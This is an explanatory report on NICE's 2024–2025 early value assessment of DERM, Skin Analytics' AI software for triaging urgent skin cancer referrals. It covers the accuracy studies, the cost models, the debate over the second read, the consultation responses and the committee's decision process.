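# NICE's early value assessment of DERM, an AI system for triaging suspected skin cancer

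## The urgent skin cancer pathway, DERM and the decision before NICE

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is software from the British company Skin Analytics. It analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions and labels each lesion as a suspected cancer, a pre-cancer or a benign growth. On 1 May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which treatments and technologies to use, recommended DERM for three years of NHS use while more evidence is collected. The guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), applies to adults whose GP has referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer.

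Hospitals can use DERM to aid a dermatologist, who makes the decision, or let it act autonomously, which NICE also calls automated use. In autonomous use, a benign label takes the patient off the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician reviewing the case. If DERM labels a cancer benign, the patient is sent home reassured. NICE attached conditions to its recommendation because of this risk, and in an August 2024 draft it had proposed that DERM be used only in research.

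### The pathway and its queue

Most skin cancers are melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas or basal cell carcinomas. A GP makes the first assessment and chooses between an urgent and a routine referral. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2024), the papers for the first committee meeting on DERM, sets out the criteria. A pigmented lesion warrants urgent referral as a possible melanoma if it scores three or more on a weighted seven-point checklist. Any suspected squamous cell carcinoma also warrants urgent referral. A suspected basal cell carcinoma normally gets a routine referral, unless its site or size makes delay risky. The NHS should diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days of an urgent referral.

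GPs receive little in-depth training in dermatology, and many have no dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that lets them tell many harmless lesions from dangerous ones, so they refer readily. According to NICE, UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only about 6% of those turn out to be cancer. That works out at roughly 720,000 urgent referrals and 43,000 cancers a year.

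Too few specialists are available to see everyone who is referred. NICE cites a national review from August 2021 that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies, with at least ten NHS trusts having no dermatology consultant at all. Those figures were nearly four years old when the guidance came out. In July 2024, dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 appointments, and only 63% fell within the 18-week target. Urgent referrals are seen first, so people with psoriasis and other painful inflammatory conditions, who often need to see a dermatologist in person, wait longer.

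The NHS already had one remedy for the backlog, teledermatology, which it added to the urgent pathway in 2022. A hospital dermatologist assesses photographs remotely and calls in only the patients who need a closer look. Many areas still send every suspected skin cancer to a face-to-face appointment instead. DERM depends on teledermatology because it needs staff who can take good medical photographs. This makes the case for DERM harder to prove, because a hospital that can photograph lesions for DERM can also show the same photographs to a dermatologist. DERM therefore has to improve on teledermatology as well as on face-to-face appointments.

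### From the GP to the result

Suppose a GP finds a changing mole on a patient's forearm and makes an urgent referral. The patient goes to a clinic to have the mole photographed. Staff there explain that the hospital uses AI and ask for informed consent, which the patient can decline to give. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer with the right training then presses a smartphone fitted with a dermoscopic lens against the skin, takes the picture and uploads it. Pen marks, stickers and rulers must be kept out of the frame because they can interfere with the analysis.

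Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) describes how the software works in three stages. First, it checks that the image shows skin and is of the expected type. Next, it rejects pictures that are too dark or too blurred, which staff must retake. Then it analyses the lesion and returns a suspected diagnosis, normally in under 20 seconds. The diagnosis falls into one of seven classes, listed here with the most serious first. The last column gives the default target for sensitivity, the share of lesions of that type that the test catches.

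| Class | What it is | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment-producing cells | 95% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Cancer of the outer skin that can spread | 95% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Usually slow-growing cancer that rarely spreads | 90% |
| Bowen's disease (intraepidermal carcinoma) | Abnormal cells still confined to the outermost layer | 90% |
| Actinic keratosis | Sun-damaged patch that can become cancer | 90% |
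| Atypical naevus | Unusual-looking mole | None listed |
| Benign | Ordinary moles, age spots, seborrhoeic keratoses and similar growths | None listed |

Each of the first five classes has its own threshold. When a lesion passes more than one, DERM reports the most severe diagnosis, so a mole with features of both melanoma and a harmless growth is reported as a possible melanoma. Lower thresholds catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. A hospital can agree different settings with Skin Analytics. The company's *Instructions For Use* (2024) gave the same percentages as minimum levels; the current edition gives them as targets.

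If DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides on a plan. If the label is benign and the hospital uses DERM autonomously, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with safety-netting advice to watch the lesion and go back to the GP if it changes or the worry persists. Some hospitals add a second read, in which a healthcare professional checks the lesions that DERM has assessed. Without a second read, a dermatologist will catch DERM's false alarms, but only the patient or the GP can catch a cancer that DERM missed. Skin Analytics assigns the decision about the patient's care to a role it calls the "Pathway Responsible Owner", even where nobody reviews the individual case.

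DERM analyses only the image. It does not use the patient's age, the lesion's position or any recent change, even where the hospital's system has recorded them, and it assesses each lesion independently of the patient's others. A dermatologist seeing the patient in person can ask questions and examine the rest of the skin, although clinical experts told NICE that full-body examinations were not practical at current staffing levels.

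Some people on the urgent pathway have an inflammatory condition or another harmless but troublesome lesion that still needs treatment, and DERM can identify only a handful of benign types. A dermatologist might diagnose and treat the problem at the first appointment, but a patient discharged autonomously by DERM may have to join a routine waiting list. The clinical experts who advised NICE worried about this delay. They also questioned how much specialist time DERM would free if many of the people it discharged returned through that list.

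### Lesions that DERM cannot assess

DERM is for adults only. Under its instructions, staff must not use it on lesions on the palms or soles (acral lesions), under the nails, in the eyes or on mucosal surfaces such as the inside of the mouth. They also must not use it if hair, a tattoo or a scar obscures the lesion, if the skin is open or ulcerated, if the lesion has already been biopsied, or if it is too big for the imaging equipment to capture whole. These patients need a dermatologist's assessment, in person or from photographs, so the exclusions limit how much work DERM can take over.

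They also affect some groups more than others. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have acral lesions, which carry a higher risk of cancer. Skin Analytics separately advises caution when using DERM on Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6 (brown and black skin, on a six-point scale of skin colour and reaction to sun), because it has tested DERM mostly on lighter skin.

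DERM has no class for some rare cancers, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, which the company warns the software does not screen for. A photographer can recognise a lesion on the sole of a foot and divert the patient, but cannot do this for a rare cancer that no one has yet recognised.

The algorithm is fixed. It does not keep learning from the patients it assesses, and changes only when Skin Analytics releases a new version. This makes DERM easier to evaluate, because the software stays the same throughout a study, but results from one version do not automatically hold for the next. The system that NICE assessed took only dermoscopic images. Version 5.0, which Skin Analytics describes in its 2026 instructions, also accepts ordinary photographs. The company expects more false alarms from photographs alone, and limits their use to patients without access to dermoscopy and lesions too large for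 the lens. In June 2026 HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reported the launch of DERM Zero, which runs on a standard smartphone.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags as cancer. Specificity is the share of non-cancers that it correctly clears. For a triage tool, low sensitivity means missed cancers, and low specificity means dermatologists still have to look at most of the harmless lesions. A discharged patient would want to know the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared lesions that are in fact free of cancer.

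Negative predictive value depends heavily on how common cancer is in the group. Among 1,000 urgent referrals with one lesion each, 60 lesions would be cancers at NICE's figure of 6%. A hypothetical test with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity would flag 57 of the cancers, miss three, and clear 470 of the 940 harmless lesions. Of the 473 people it discharged, 470 would be free of cancer, a negative predictive value of 99.4%.

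In *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, Skin Analytics advertises 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, against 98.9% for dermatologists. These figures appear to be negative predictive values, meaning the share of cleared cases that are not cancer. If so, 94% is a fairer baseline than zero, because discharging everyone on the pathway unseen would score 94%. The figures also leave out how many harmless lesions the test cleared, which determines how much of dermatologists' time it saves.

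### What the class III mark permits

DERM is legally a medical device. British and EU law both sort devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. According to *Regulation*, an NHS guide for developers, class IIa includes software whose information may feed into a diagnosis or clinical decision, and class III includes software that informs decisions which could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. A higher class brings stricter scrutiny because an error could do more harm, but it doesn't mean the device is more accurate. For classes IIa and above, an independent body must assess the device before the maker can apply a UKCA mark (for Great Britain) or a CE mark (for the EU). Great Britain still accepts CE marks, with a last deadline of 30 June 2030, according to the government's *Guidance on Class I medical devices*.

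Version 3.0 of DERM obtained a class IIa UKCA mark in March 2022 (NICE, *Regulatory information*). DERM was still in class IIa when NICE published its draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), but had a class III CE mark by the final guidance. Skin Analytics announced the new mark on 6 February 2025, according to its news list (*Regulatory Certification*), and the trade press reported it four days later. The certificate may be slightly older, because Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2025), which has a review date of January 2025, already declares that DERM meets the EU regulation.

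Skin Analytics says the mark allows DERM to clear patients "without requiring a doctor to check its work" and calls it the first legal authorisation of its kind. In Britain the change was smaller than that wording suggests. The company had told NICE by January 2024 that the class IIa mark already allowed autonomous use, and its 2024 instructions for DERM provide for this. But those instructions also included fallback text, for hospitals that had not set up referral recommendations, that described DERM as "an adjunctive tool" not meant to replace clinical decision-making. The 2025 edition dropped that text and described DERM as primarily an automated tool whose output can lead to discharge without a second read.

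So the mark removed a doubt about whether DERM's certification matched its use. NICE still had to consider whether the NHS should buy the software and whether it does better than the teledermatology services that hospitals already run.

### What NICE had to decide

NICE normally wants substantial evidence before it backs a technology. Its early value assessment, since renamed early-use HealthTech guidance, is a faster review of promising products whose evidence is still incomplete. NICE's *Interim process and methods for early value assessment* sets out a timeline of about six months. An external assessment group, which for DERM was a team at the University of York, reviews the studies quickly, without the full critical appraisal that a standard evaluation requires. A committee then weighs the evidence. DERM's assessment took much longer than planned. The committee first met in January 2024,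 and NICE published its final guidance almost 16 months later.

The committee can reach one of three decisions, and NICE gave its members a chart with criteria for choosing between them. It can recommend use while evidence is collected if professionals and patients show some acceptance of the technology, and if both the evidence of potential benefit and the risks of use during data collection are acceptable. It can confine the technology to research if there is significant uncertainty about its risks, its benefits or how it would fit into NHS pathways. It can decline to recommend a technology that is unlikely to meet the need or might cause harm even within a study.

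Conditional use requires a plausible case that the technology will meet the need, not proof that it works, so gaps in the evidence do not by themselves rule it out. It is harder to judge whether patients can safely be exposed to the technology while those gaps remain. Under NICE's process, the committee should therefore also consider whether safeguards could reduce the risks in the meantime, along with the views of people who use the technology and the likely size of its effects on patients and the NHS.

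The final recommendation also lets hospitals pay for DERM from core NHS budgets. Under the research-only draft, they could have used it only with money from the company, research grants or other non-core NHS funds.

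## The evidence on accuracy, capacity and cost

Two studies compared DERM directly with dermatologists on the same lesions. DERM caught about as many cancers as dermatologists in clinic but cleared far fewer harmless lesions. It did about as well as a teledermatology service on both measures. Both studies have weaknesses that make these results less certain than they look. The financial case for DERM depends on how many harmless lesions teledermatology clears without it, and estimates of this differ widely.

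### DERM against dermatologists

The DERM-003 study ran at four NHS trusts from June 2020 to February 2022. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, analysed 585 lesions on 544 patients. Staff photographed the lesions with three smartphones, and DERM assessed the pictures after the study had ended, so its output could not affect anyone's care. Biopsies determined the diagnosis for about two thirds of the lesions. Skin Analytics staff wrote the paper with NHS dermatologists.

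DERM's sensitivity was 96.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 98.0%), compared with 93.8% (90.0% to 96.3%) for the dermatologists. Its specificity was 45.0% (39.5% to 50.6%), compared with 77.4% (72.4% to 81.8%) for the dermatologists. DERM therefore wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless lesions, while the dermatologists wrongly flagged fewer than a quarter.

That gap may not hold in the urgent pathway. The patients were already in dermatology clinics with lesions that a dermatologist found suspicious, and 44% of the lesions were cancers, so many of the harmless ones probably looked like cancer. NICE's committee was also concerned that, where nobody took a biopsy, the study treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct. Dermatologists' accuracy on those lesions was therefore measured partly against dermatologists' own opinion.

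DERM's results also varied with the phone used. The figures above come from the newer of two iPhones. DERM gave a lesion the same label on both iPhones only 73% of the time, and on an iPhone and a Samsung about 61% of the time.

DERM-005 came closer to NICE's question because it compared DERM with teledermatology in people referred from primary care. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports the study, which ran at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London from February 2020 to August 2021. A consultant dermatologist assessed professional photographs with the referral letter and medical history, while DERM assessed only smartphone pictures. Skin Analytics and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded the study, and several authors were Skin Analytics employees with shares or share options.

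The 789 lesions included 67 cancers, of which eight were melanomas. Teledermatologists had a sensitivity of 97.0% (88.7% to 99.5%) and a specificity of 71.9% (68.4% to 75.1%). NICE quotes a sensitivity of 94.0% (84.7% to 98.1%) and a specificity of 73.3% (69.9% to 76.4%) for DERM. These DERM figures come from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, using the thresholds hospitals had in live use. With the thresholds chosen for the study's secondary analyses, DERM's sensitivity was lower, at 91.0% (80.9% to 96.3%), and its specificity was higher, at 83.2% (80.3% to 85.9%).

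With the study thresholds, DERM missed six cancers, including a melanoma it labelled benign. With the hospital thresholds, it caught all eight melanomas but missed four basal cell carcinomas, while the teledermatologists missed two cancers. The paper's main finding, that DERM correctly cleared significantly more lesions than teledermatologists, applies to the study thresholds. With the hospital thresholds, DERM's advantage in specificity falls to 1.4 percentage points.

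Even the 73.3% figure overstates how many people DERM could discharge. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues counted a non-cancer as correctly cleared even if DERM labelled it a pre-cancer, but in NHS use a dermatologist reviews those cases. DERM labelled 300 of the 789 lesions as cancer or pre-cancer, which leaves at most 62% for discharge.

Neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists are equally sensitive. Testing this requires setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and including enough cancers to rule out a larger one. NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that it had no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. With 67 cancers, the intervals could easily overlap even if DERM were less sensitive. The DERM-005 result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 85%.

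Some errors could also make DERM look less accurate than it is. With the hospital thresholds, it flagged 35 lesions that teledermatologists had discharged, and nobody followed those patients up. Any cancer among those lesions would have been counted as a false positive for DERM.

### Results from hospitals already using DERM

NICE's January 2024 papers include a third study, by Thomas and colleagues (2023), of 8,571 lesions at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. The algorithm was changed partway through the study to improve specificity. With the newer version, sensitivity was 98.9% (96.0% to 99.7%) in Birmingham and 100% (94.7% to 100%) in West Suffolk. Specificity was 64.8% (62.9% to 66.7%) in Birmingham and 60.6% (56.6% to 64.5%) in West Suffolk. NICE's final guidance gives specificity as 70.1% to 73.4%, but NICE's July 2024 slides give those figures as the share of benign lesions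 that DERM labelled benign, which is a different measure.

The York group rated all three studies at high risk of selection bias because the studies excluded lesions that DERM cannot assess but a dermatologist would normally see. All three also used older versions of DERM, with different thresholds from the version then used in the NHS.

Skin Analytics' own surveillance data are far larger, covering 85,955 lesions on 72,390 people at 17 NHS sites between April 2020 and November 2023. Only 27,747 lesions could be used to calculate sensitivity, because the rest had no final diagnosis, came from outside secondary care, or had not gone through a recent version of DERM. In this group DERM flagged 3,608 of 3,708 cancers, or 97%. The 100 it marked for discharge included 33 of the 664 melanomas. It also marked 53% of the non-cancerous lesions for discharge.

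These figures depend on finding the cancers that DERM missed. If DERM labelled a lesion benign and a dermatologist agreed, the patient went home without further tests. A cancer that both overlooked would enter the data as a correct discharge. If one in 200 of the lesions that DERM marked for discharge were an undetected cancer, DERM's sensitivity would fall from 97.3% to 95.7%.

A more independent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, appeared in June 2026, after NICE's decision. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), who work for the NHS and the University of Manchester, followed the first 1,230 lesions that went through DERM at their hospital trust in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. Among 353 lesions with biopsy results, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% (90.5% to 98.1%) and dermatologists' was 88.5% (82.3% to 93.2%).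 Specificity was 21% (15.6% to 27.2%) for DERM and 61% (53.9% to 67.7%) for dermatologists.

Neither comparison shows how DERM would perform alone on the whole pathway. Most of the harmless lesions it cleared never reached a biopsy, which lowers its measured specificity. The dermatologists' sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted only the first diagnosis on each biopsy request, although the dermatologists had been worried enough to request every biopsy.

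Human checks on discharges caught four cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. The reviewers had checked 311 lesions that DERM had assessed and sent 80 to clinic. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing human checks may be premature. Three more cancers, one an invasive melanoma, were among lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer. Those patients got a clinic appointment, but a hospital that gave such lesions low priority could have delayed the diagnosis.

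### What the figures mean for 1,000 lesions

During consultation on the draft, NHS England said NICE should have analysed negative predictive value. That measure is little help in comparing DERM with the alternatives. The table applies each pair of results to 1,000 eligible lesions, again with 60 cancers. The first row combines the 97% sensitivity in the company's data with the 42% specificity in its cost model.

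| Who or what decides | Cancers missed | Harmless lesions cleared | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM, company figures | 2 | 395 | 99.5% |
| DERM, DERM-003 | 2 | 423 | 99.4% |
| Dermatologists in clinic, DERM-003 | 4 | 728 | 99.5% |
| DERM, DERM-005 (hospital thresholds) | 4 | 689 | 99.5% |
| Teledermatologists, DERM-005 | 2 | 676 | 99.7% |
| Nobody: everyone discharged | 60 | 940 | 94.0% |

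Negative predictive value changes by only 0.3 percentage points from the first row to the fifth, but the number of missed cancers doubles and the number of cleared lesions ranges from 395 to 728.

The baseline is even higher for melanoma alone. In 2024, Edge Health, a consultancy that evaluated DERM for NHS England, reported negative predictive values for melanoma of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists, the same figures that Skin Analytics advertises. England has about 15,900 melanomas and 720,000 urgent skin referrals a year. Even if every melanoma came through an urgent referral, 97.8% of referrals would be free of melanoma, so discharging everyone would give a negative predictive value of at least 97.8%.

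### Black and brown skin

Hardly anyone with dark skin took part in the two comparative studies. DERM-003 had two Black participants out of 544, which NICE rounds to 0%. DERM-005 had eight out of 622 and found no cancers in people with darker skin.

The company's data to January 2024 contain more cases. DERM assessed 1,474 lesions on people with Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6. Of these, 1,026 had a confirmed diagnosis, about 3% of all confirmed lesions. DERM caught all 26 cancers among them. In people with lighter skin, it caught 4,783 of 4,921 cancers, or 97%.

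DERM detected all 26 cancers, which is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 87% to 100%. Only three of the 26 were melanomas, and detecting all three is compatible with a true sensitivity for melanoma below 30%. The York group thought that DERM should remain accurate in darker skin and suggested continued monitoring. NICE's committee wanted a healthcare professional to check cases in people with darker skin until more data exist.

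More data on darker skin will come slowly, because people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. Clinical experts also told NICE that future studies should assess skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which measures melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale.

DERM also raised false alarms in this group. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, it labelled only 39 of 88 benign lesions (44%) on skin types 5 and 6 as benign. That count combines results from the older and newer versions of the software, so readers cannot tell from it whether DERM does worse on dark skin than on light skin.

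### How much work DERM could take over

Using company data from Birmingham and from Chelsea and Westminster, the York group estimated that DERM acting alone would send 47.7% of the lesions it can assess to a dermatologist, roughly halving referrals. The rest would leave the pathway or be treated locally. About 0.8% of all the lesions would be cancers that DERM had wrongly discharged, mostly basal cell carcinomas. Of the lesions sent to a dermatologist, 64% would be false alarms.

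The estimate is somewhat generous because the York group assumed that actinic keratoses and atypical moles need no referral, although the usual NHS pathway sends pre-cancers to a dermatologist. In the company's wider data, DERM marked 46% of lesions for discharge.

The discharge rate of 46% to 52% applies only to eligible lesions. The studies excluded 15.6% to 27.4% of lesions as unsuitable, and the company reports that about 25% of lesions in NHS use are ineligible. With a quarter excluded, that rate would take 35% to 39% of all lesions off dermatologists' lists. A clinician at the first trust to set up urgent teledermatology told NICE that 37% of its cases were suitable for discharge without review. In Manchester, where people checked every proposed discharge, 22% of lesions left the pathway before a face-to-face appointment.

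How much of this is a gain depends on what the hospital did before. NICE concluded that DERM may discharge about as many people as teledermatology does by itself. NHS England and Skin Analytics objected that every teledermatology case still takes up a dermatologist's time. This is a strong objection, because two services can discharge the same number of patients while using very different amounts of specialist time.

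Direct estimates of the time saved are modest. Unity Insights and the University of Surrey, which evaluated DERM at four sites for an NHS award scheme, calculated that it saves 9% to 17% more consultant time than ordinary teledermatology. Dermatologists there said Skin Analytics' platform had cut a remote review from seven minutes to one. They credited software that was easier to use, so a hospital might get some of that benefit from a better image viewer without any AI.

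Saving dermatologists time does not always shorten patients' waits. In a pilot in Leicestershire, people with a possible melanoma waited 21 days on the DERM pathway, compared with 13 days under standard care. Edge Health, which evaluated the pilot, blamed the longer wait on delays in scheduling appointments.

### Price and value for money

DERM costs £30 per referral. Letting NHS staff review cases on the platform adds £8.20, and hospitals that share enough biopsy results with the company get £2.30 off, which brings the total to £35.90. A second read by one of the company's dermatologists costs another £17.

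NICE's staff compared the cost of DERM with that of a first dermatology appointment, which costs the NHS £160 on average. They estimated that using DERM across England would cost £20.6 million a year, so it would pay for itself by avoiding about 129,000 appointments, or 18% of urgent referrals. Avoiding 40% would save £25.4 million. The actual savings would be smaller, because the £160 includes buildings and other overheads that a hospital still has to pay for. The calculation also doesn't account for the appointments that teledermatology could avoid without DERM.

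Skin Analytics and the Exeter Test Group, based at the University of Exeter's medical school, built a model that includes teledermatology. In the model, the average cost of assessing a patient is £118 with DERM alone, £146 with teledermatology and £172 with DERM plus a second read. Over the longer term, DERM alone saves £27 per patient compared with teledermatology and slightly improves health.

The York group objected to several of the model's assumptions. It assumes that a missed basal cell carcinoma never grows, so missing one saves the NHS the cost of removing it. It also assumes, without sufficient evidence, that dermatologists' sensitivity in clinic rises to 99% once DERM or teledermatology has filtered their patients.

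The model's most important assumption is that teledermatology has a specificity of 35%. That figure comes from sites piloting DERM, most of which were not set up for teledermatology. A review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, found 84.3%. Among 940 harmless lesions, teledermatology would clear 329 at 35% specificity and 792 at 84.3%, while DERM would clear 395 at the model's 42%. When the York group used Cochrane's accuracy figures instead of the model's, DERM became more expensive than teledermatology, with or without a second read.

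DERM-005 measured teledermatology's specificity at 71.9% in a service that had been running since 2017. A hospital with a similarly good service might therefore pay more with DERM than without it, while one that sees every patient face to face has more to gain from DERM. NICE accepted that DERM could be cost-effective compared with face-to-face assessment, but said the comparison with well-established teledermatology was uncertain.

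But hospitals consider more than cost per patient. Shorter waits for people with other skin diseases are hard to value in the models, and a hospital cannot easily hire another dermatologist even if it has the money. Chelsea and Westminster already had an experienced teledermatology service, but adopted DERM because that service could not keep up with the rise in urgent referrals.

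## From research only to conditional use, August 2024 to May 2025

NICE paused its work on DERM in January 2024 for further discussions, and the committee met again on 17 July with new data. On 28 August NICE opened a four-week consultation on a draft in which the committee asked for more research before the NHS used DERM. The draft also covered Moleanalyzer pro, software that scores lesions for signs of melanoma. NICE later dropped that product because its maker does not intend it for triaging urgent referrals.

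Some hospitals were already using DERM outside research. Skin Analytics told NICE that more than 120,000 NHS patients had gone through its pathways at over 20 sites, and one trust had signed contracts to keep using the software. A recommendation that ruled out core NHS funding therefore threatened existing services.

### Why the committee held back

Missed melanomas were the committee's main safety concern. In the company's data, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 95%, which the committee took to mean that "1 in 20 melanomas could be misdiagnosed" and the person wrongly discharged. The committee also thought it was unclear whether DERM was as sensitive as teledermatology. The York group had not systematically reviewed the accuracy of teledermatology, so the committee had no firm figure to compare with DERM's.

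The committee's lay members preferred a face-to-face assessment, which they thought was more thorough. They were most worried about using AI without a second read, because a missed skin cancer can be fatal. They also expected some patients to distrust a benign result from software alone and go back to their GP, which would reduce the amount of work saved for the NHS.

In July, NICE had shown the committee several ways to limit the danger. Discharge letters would tell patients that a benign result was not certain. Chelsea and Westminster would text every discharged patient after six and twelve months, and phone those who did not reply. Skin Analytics would send a set share of cases to human reviewers as a check on DERM, and after any missed cancer it would consider bringing back the second read. Of these measures, the committee discussed only the second read in the draft.

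### The dilemma of the second read

A second read of the images from people DERM has cleared could catch melanomas it missed. Using data from Edge Health, the York group estimated that this could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, missed cancers would fall from three to about one. But someone would have to review the images of more than 470 people to catch those two extra cancers, which is the work DERM is meant to remove.

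Reviewers also reversed many of DERM's decisions, as figures collected by NICE show.

| Where | Proposed discharges overturned | What hospital dermatologists then found |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 39.6% | No cancers |
| West Suffolk | 49.2% | No cancers |
| Four sites evaluated by Unity Insights and Surrey | 35.7% | Seven cancers in 754 cases; 41% discharged after all |
| Leicestershire pilot | 29% | 76% benign |

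DERM recommended discharge in about 2,110 cases at the four sites, so reviewers checked roughly 300 cases for every cancer they caught. The rate was higher in the later Manchester study, at four cancers in 311 checks.

A hospital can pay Skin Analytics' own dermatologists to do the second read instead of its staff, but every case they overturn still comes back to the hospital. In the company's cost model, DERM alone discharges 36.9% of patients, DERM with a second read discharges 15.7%, and teledermatology discharges 30.9%. On those figures, a hospital that reviewed every benign result would discharge fewer patients at this stage than one using teledermatology without AI. The model may underestimate discharges after a second read, because it implies that reviewers overturn more than half of DERM's discharges, a higher share than any service in the table recorded.

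Unity Insights and Surrey told NICE that some clinicians at the four sites were nervous about losing the second read but did not rule out dropping it as more data came in. The committee acknowledged in the draft that a second read could reduce the risk of missed cancers, but it was not sure that DERM would free any specialist time with a second read in place.

### The consultation

NICE published 191 comments from 14 respondents. Skin Analytics and NHS England wrote nearly half of them, and both wanted the committee to change its mind.

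Skin Analytics objected that the committee had said DERM misses one melanoma in 20 without saying how many dermatologists miss. It argued that dermatologists who see patients in person miss at least as many, and cited a Cochrane review that put their sensitivity at 92%. NHS England made the same objection, which was fair because the committee could not judge whether DERM added to the risk without knowing the existing risk. But the 92% and DERM's 95% come from different groups of patients, and only DERM-003 and DERM-005 tested DERM and dermatologists on the same lesions. NICE left the sentence with the one-in-20 figure out of the final guidance.

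The company also said the committee had named two comparators but reasoned almost entirely about teledermatology, which handled fewer than half of urgent skin cancer referrals. For most patients, the alternative to DERM was a face-to-face appointment.

Both organisations argued that delay was already harming patients. Skin Analytics cited national data showing that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is diagnosed outside the urgent pathway, often after a long wait on a routine list. NHS England thought the share of cancers found through the routine route could be as high as 48%. DERM is not used on patients on the routine list, so it can help them only if it frees appointments and hospitals then give them those appointments. The committee was not convinced that DERM would free capacity overall.

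NHS England, which had requested the assessment, asked NICE to recommend DERM for use with data collection. It wanted autonomous use to be conditional on informed consent, mandatory data collection and human review for a limited period after each hospital started. It conceded that a second read takes up dermatologists' time and "may not be more efficient than a trust teledermatology clinic", so its case for DERM depended on hospitals eventually dropping the second read for most patients.

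The British Association of Dermatologists doubted that the evidence supported this. It saw no proof that DERM added anything to a well-run teledermatology service, and thought there was too little evidence to remove the second read safely. It also warned that nobody had tested the effect on the whole pathway. Patients told only that a lesion was "benign" might return to ask what it was. People who knew that a quick AI check was available might visit their GP for reassurance, which could add referrals to a system that DERM was supposed to relieve. Hospitals could end up paying for AI on top of all the existing steps.

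Several respondents asked how much more evidence would be enough. One respondent, who had co-authored DERM-005, argued that showing equal sensitivity would require a far larger study, which might be neither affordable nor ethical. The University of Birmingham's AI and digital health team suggested collecting some of the evidence, particularly on darker skin, after hospitals had started using DERM. NICE set no threshold in its replies and referred respondents to its evidence generation plan.

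### What hospitals and patients reported

Two clinicians gave NICE their trusts' counts of missed cancers. One worked at the trust that had started urgent teledermatology in 2017, evidently Chelsea and Westminster. The trust had put more than 12,000 patients through its DERM pathway since April 2022. DERM had missed six cancers: one melanoma in situ (confined to the top layer of skin), two thin invasive melanomas, two squamous cell carcinomas and one rare cancer. The clinician also knew of 18 missed or delayed diagnoses in the previous eight months on pathways without AI, including six invasive melanomas.

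These numbers do not show that DERM is safer. The clinician called the second count anecdotal and did not say how many patients it covered. Patients on the other pathways may also have had riskier lesions, including some that DERM cannot assess. The count for DERM is probably incomplete. If 6% of the lesions it assessed were cancers, six misses would imply a sensitivity of about 99%, well above the 94% that DERM-005 found at the same hospital. The clinician also listed no basal cell carcinomas, although the York group expected them to be most of the cancers that DERM wrongly discharged.

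The other trust, in rural East Anglia, had used DERM for almost 9,000 cases since October 2021. Its clinician reported four missed cancers: one lentigo maligna (an early form of melanoma), two squamous cell carcinomas and one basal cell carcinoma. For nearly all of that time the trust's dermatologists had checked DERM's benign results, so the count is weak evidence of how DERM performs alone. The trust moved to autonomous use, without those checks, in early September 2024, days after NICE had proposed restricting DERM to research.

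A third clinician, six months into a trial, had a less favourable experience. DERM was labelling ulcerated basal cell carcinomas as melanomas, and the clinician suspected that healthcare assistants were photographing ulcerated lesions because they did not recognise them as unsuitable. The clinician also found it hard to tell patients they needed no treatment after DERM had classified a lesion as high risk, and thought biopsies had probably increased as a result. By contrast, the 2017 trust reported 10% fewer biopsies. Differences in staff training or in the previous service could explain the conflicting accounts, and neither clinician described a controlled comparison.

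Unity Insights and Surrey surveyed 478 patients at the four sites, and 85% rated the service good or very good, according to NICE. About 18% were not confident about AI helping with their diagnosis, and 13% were uncomfortable with it. But the evaluators noted that staff had generally told patients that a dermatologist would also look at the images. That reassurance was important to some patients' acceptance of AI. The survey therefore shows that people accept DERM with a second read, but not whether they would accept it alone.

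Other surveys dealt more directly with replacing doctors. Edge Health surveyed 115 patients. They welcomed AI as an aid to doctors but were warier of it as a substitute. In DERM-005, most patients said they would rather have a computer assess their lesion than wait weeks to see a dermatologist.

NHS England told NICE that 99.95% of patients had consented at one trust using DERM autonomously. This is better evidence of acceptance than the surveys, because these patients were agreeing to autonomous assessment. But anyone who refused had to join a waiting list for a dermatologist. The clinician who complained about false alarms also said that many patients arrived without fully understanding the pathway, despite good leaflets.

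### The resolution

The committee discussed the comments on 22 October 2024. NICE has not published the recommendation that followed, and its list of documents for the assessment includes no draft from that meeting. The committee cannot have recommended conditional use, because a panel later overturned its recommendation for not doing so. It probably kept the research-only recommendation.

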